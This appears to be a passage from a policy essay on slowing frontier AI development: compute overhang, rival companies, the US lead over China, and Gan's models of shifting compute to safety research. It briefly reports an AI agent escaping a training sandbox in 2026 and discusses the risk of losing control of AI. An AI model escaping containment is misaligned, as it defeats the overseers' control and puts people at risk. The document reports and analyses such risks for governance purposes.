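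In the same document, OpenAI still thought it important for the most advanced developers to agree at some point to limit the growth of computing power for new models. It also thought they would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

The size of an overhang depends on the kind of limit. Suppose effective compute would grow ninefold a year without restriction, with hardware and methods each contributing a factor of three. A ban on larger training runs stops this growth completely, while a gentler rule slows it to threefold a year. The table shows how far a company could jump if the government suddenly lifted either rule.

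| Time under the rule | Jump after a complete stop | Jump after slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1 year | 9-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 81-fold | 9-fold |

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses this reasoning against six-month pauses. Its author thinks preparation is most valuable in a "critical window" shortly before a dangerous capability arrives, when researchers can study something close to the real danger. A pause that ends before the window opens adds no time inside it. After the pause, capability rises faster than it would have otherwise, though it doesn't fully catch up. If that faster growth happens during the window, the window is shorter than it would have been without the pause. A cap on capability that rises slowly throughout the window lengthens it.

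The essay also points out that during a long restriction, chips and methods keep improving, which makes the forbidden level cheaper to reach. More companies and countries are then able to break the rule, and each has more to gain by doing so.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades the limit, and if progress can then catch up most of the way to where it would have been. A government could avoid the first condition by raising the limit gradually, though it can't guarantee that its successors will do the same.

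The table also assumes that methods keep improving at the old rate. Whether they do depends on what the rule restricts. If a company is barred from training a larger model but can do unlimited research, new methods accumulate. This is why annawang would let training continue during the wait and restrict only the model's use. A cap on research compute or a wait before using new models also slows the discovery of methods, so fewer accumulate.

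A company that had moved computers from research to serving customers, however, could move them back within days. In Larsen and Dean's example, raising research's share of compute from 19% to 64% would more than triple the compute available for research. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research would then run about 1.8 times as fast. The sudden change would be more in the speed of research than in capability, so a developer would have some chance to notice it and respond. A single enormous training run on the same computers would give less warning.

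The overhang argument is therefore a good reason to avoid short pauses and limits that end abruptly, but it gives little reason to reject limits that last through the dangerous period and ease gradually.

### Rival companies

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and said publicly that it did so "at a real competitive cost". It now wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Häggström similarly takes Amodei's essay to mean that Anthropic will wait 14 days by itself, but 60 to 90 only if its competitors do too.

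Amodei hopes good practices will spread through what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies usually take much more interest in the practice after a few such conversations. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race. He adds that a company in second place could still set an example.

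Recruits are more likely to spread a practice that takes little effort, such as a new kind of safety report, than one that delays progress by months. A 14-day wait is short enough to spread this way. Westover asks for more, arguing that a company shows it is serious by making a real sacrifice now, since anyone can promise to stop later.

A law could bind every American company at once. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it that December, they would have begun in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before that, in 2027.

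The government would also need a way to measure how fast capabilities grow, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which measure to use.

### China

American rules don't bind Chinese companies. Westover puts the American lead at several months. On Lifland's figures, a 60-to-90-day wait would set American companies back roughly two to five months, which might eliminate that lead. A cap that set them back a year would put them behind.

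Such calculations may overstate the danger, because, as Westover notes, Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American work. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. Theft matters too, because a company with poor security can lose its lead overnight, however quickly it develops new systems.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States' AI lead over China is better measured by computing power than by months of research, because the advantage in computing power is more durable. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American company could give up part of that speed and still keep pace.

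The margin is thin, because Larsen and Dean's reallocation would cut a company's research compute to about 30% of its former level, and 30% of 3.5 is about one. If the Chinese company devoted the same share of its computers to research as the American company did before the cut, the two would have about equal research compute. The American company would keep its existing lead but would no longer extend it. A cap of 15% would put it slightly behind in research speed.

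Parrack also argues that pacing may cause less delay than it seems, because accidents cause delays too. Forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Even if American and Chinese models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China, including for defence. This argument is weaker if one model can do something that no number of slightly worse models could do, and it depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China. Parrack considers scenarios in which those controls fail, or in which China pools its computing power while American companies compete with one another.

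This suggests that the United States could accept a delay of a few months for each model without first reaching an agreement with China. It would still need an agreement if Lifland is right that alignment needs many years.

### What the extra time is for

Slower progress alone doesn't make AI safer. In Gan's earlier paper on risk ceilings, a pause reduced the risk of catastrophe because people used it for safety research. In a later paper, Gan examines where a company should find the computing power for that research, and the results raise problems for treating delay as the goal.

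Gan's imaginary company starts with 50% of its computing power in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Full-speed development again takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of losing control. The company can expand safety research by taking computing power from either of the other uses. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capabilities research slows progress. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to work but also prolongs people's exposure to existing models.

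Gan allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during those 18 months. If the company spends the freed computing power on safety, with more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% without any delay. If the original chance was 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases the accumulated danger drops by about half. For the same loss of services, the best plan Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research did better by less than one percentage point.

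Slowing down is more useful in other versions of the model. Once customers have given up a lot of computing power, each further cut hurts them more, and it becomes better to take it from capabilities research instead. The same is true if research already uses most of the company's computing power. Gan puts the threshold at about 64%. In one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, taking computing power from capabilities research is the better choice.

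Gan doesn't offer these percentages as forecasts, and they depend on the assumption that safety research reliably produces useful knowledge. If the research mainly produced ways to make test results look better, the company would pay for it and be no safer.

By this reasoning, the two or three days that Anthropic may gain by delaying its training run could matter less than the 100 or so people it moved to other work. A 60-day waiting period would not require a company to move anyone. The company could keep every researcher on capabilities, working with the previous model, and learn almost nothing about the new one. A rule that also reserved staff and computing power for studying the new model would come closer to what Gan's calculation supports. It would help most if it began soon, because knowledge gained before the most dangerous models arrive reduces the risk from all of them.
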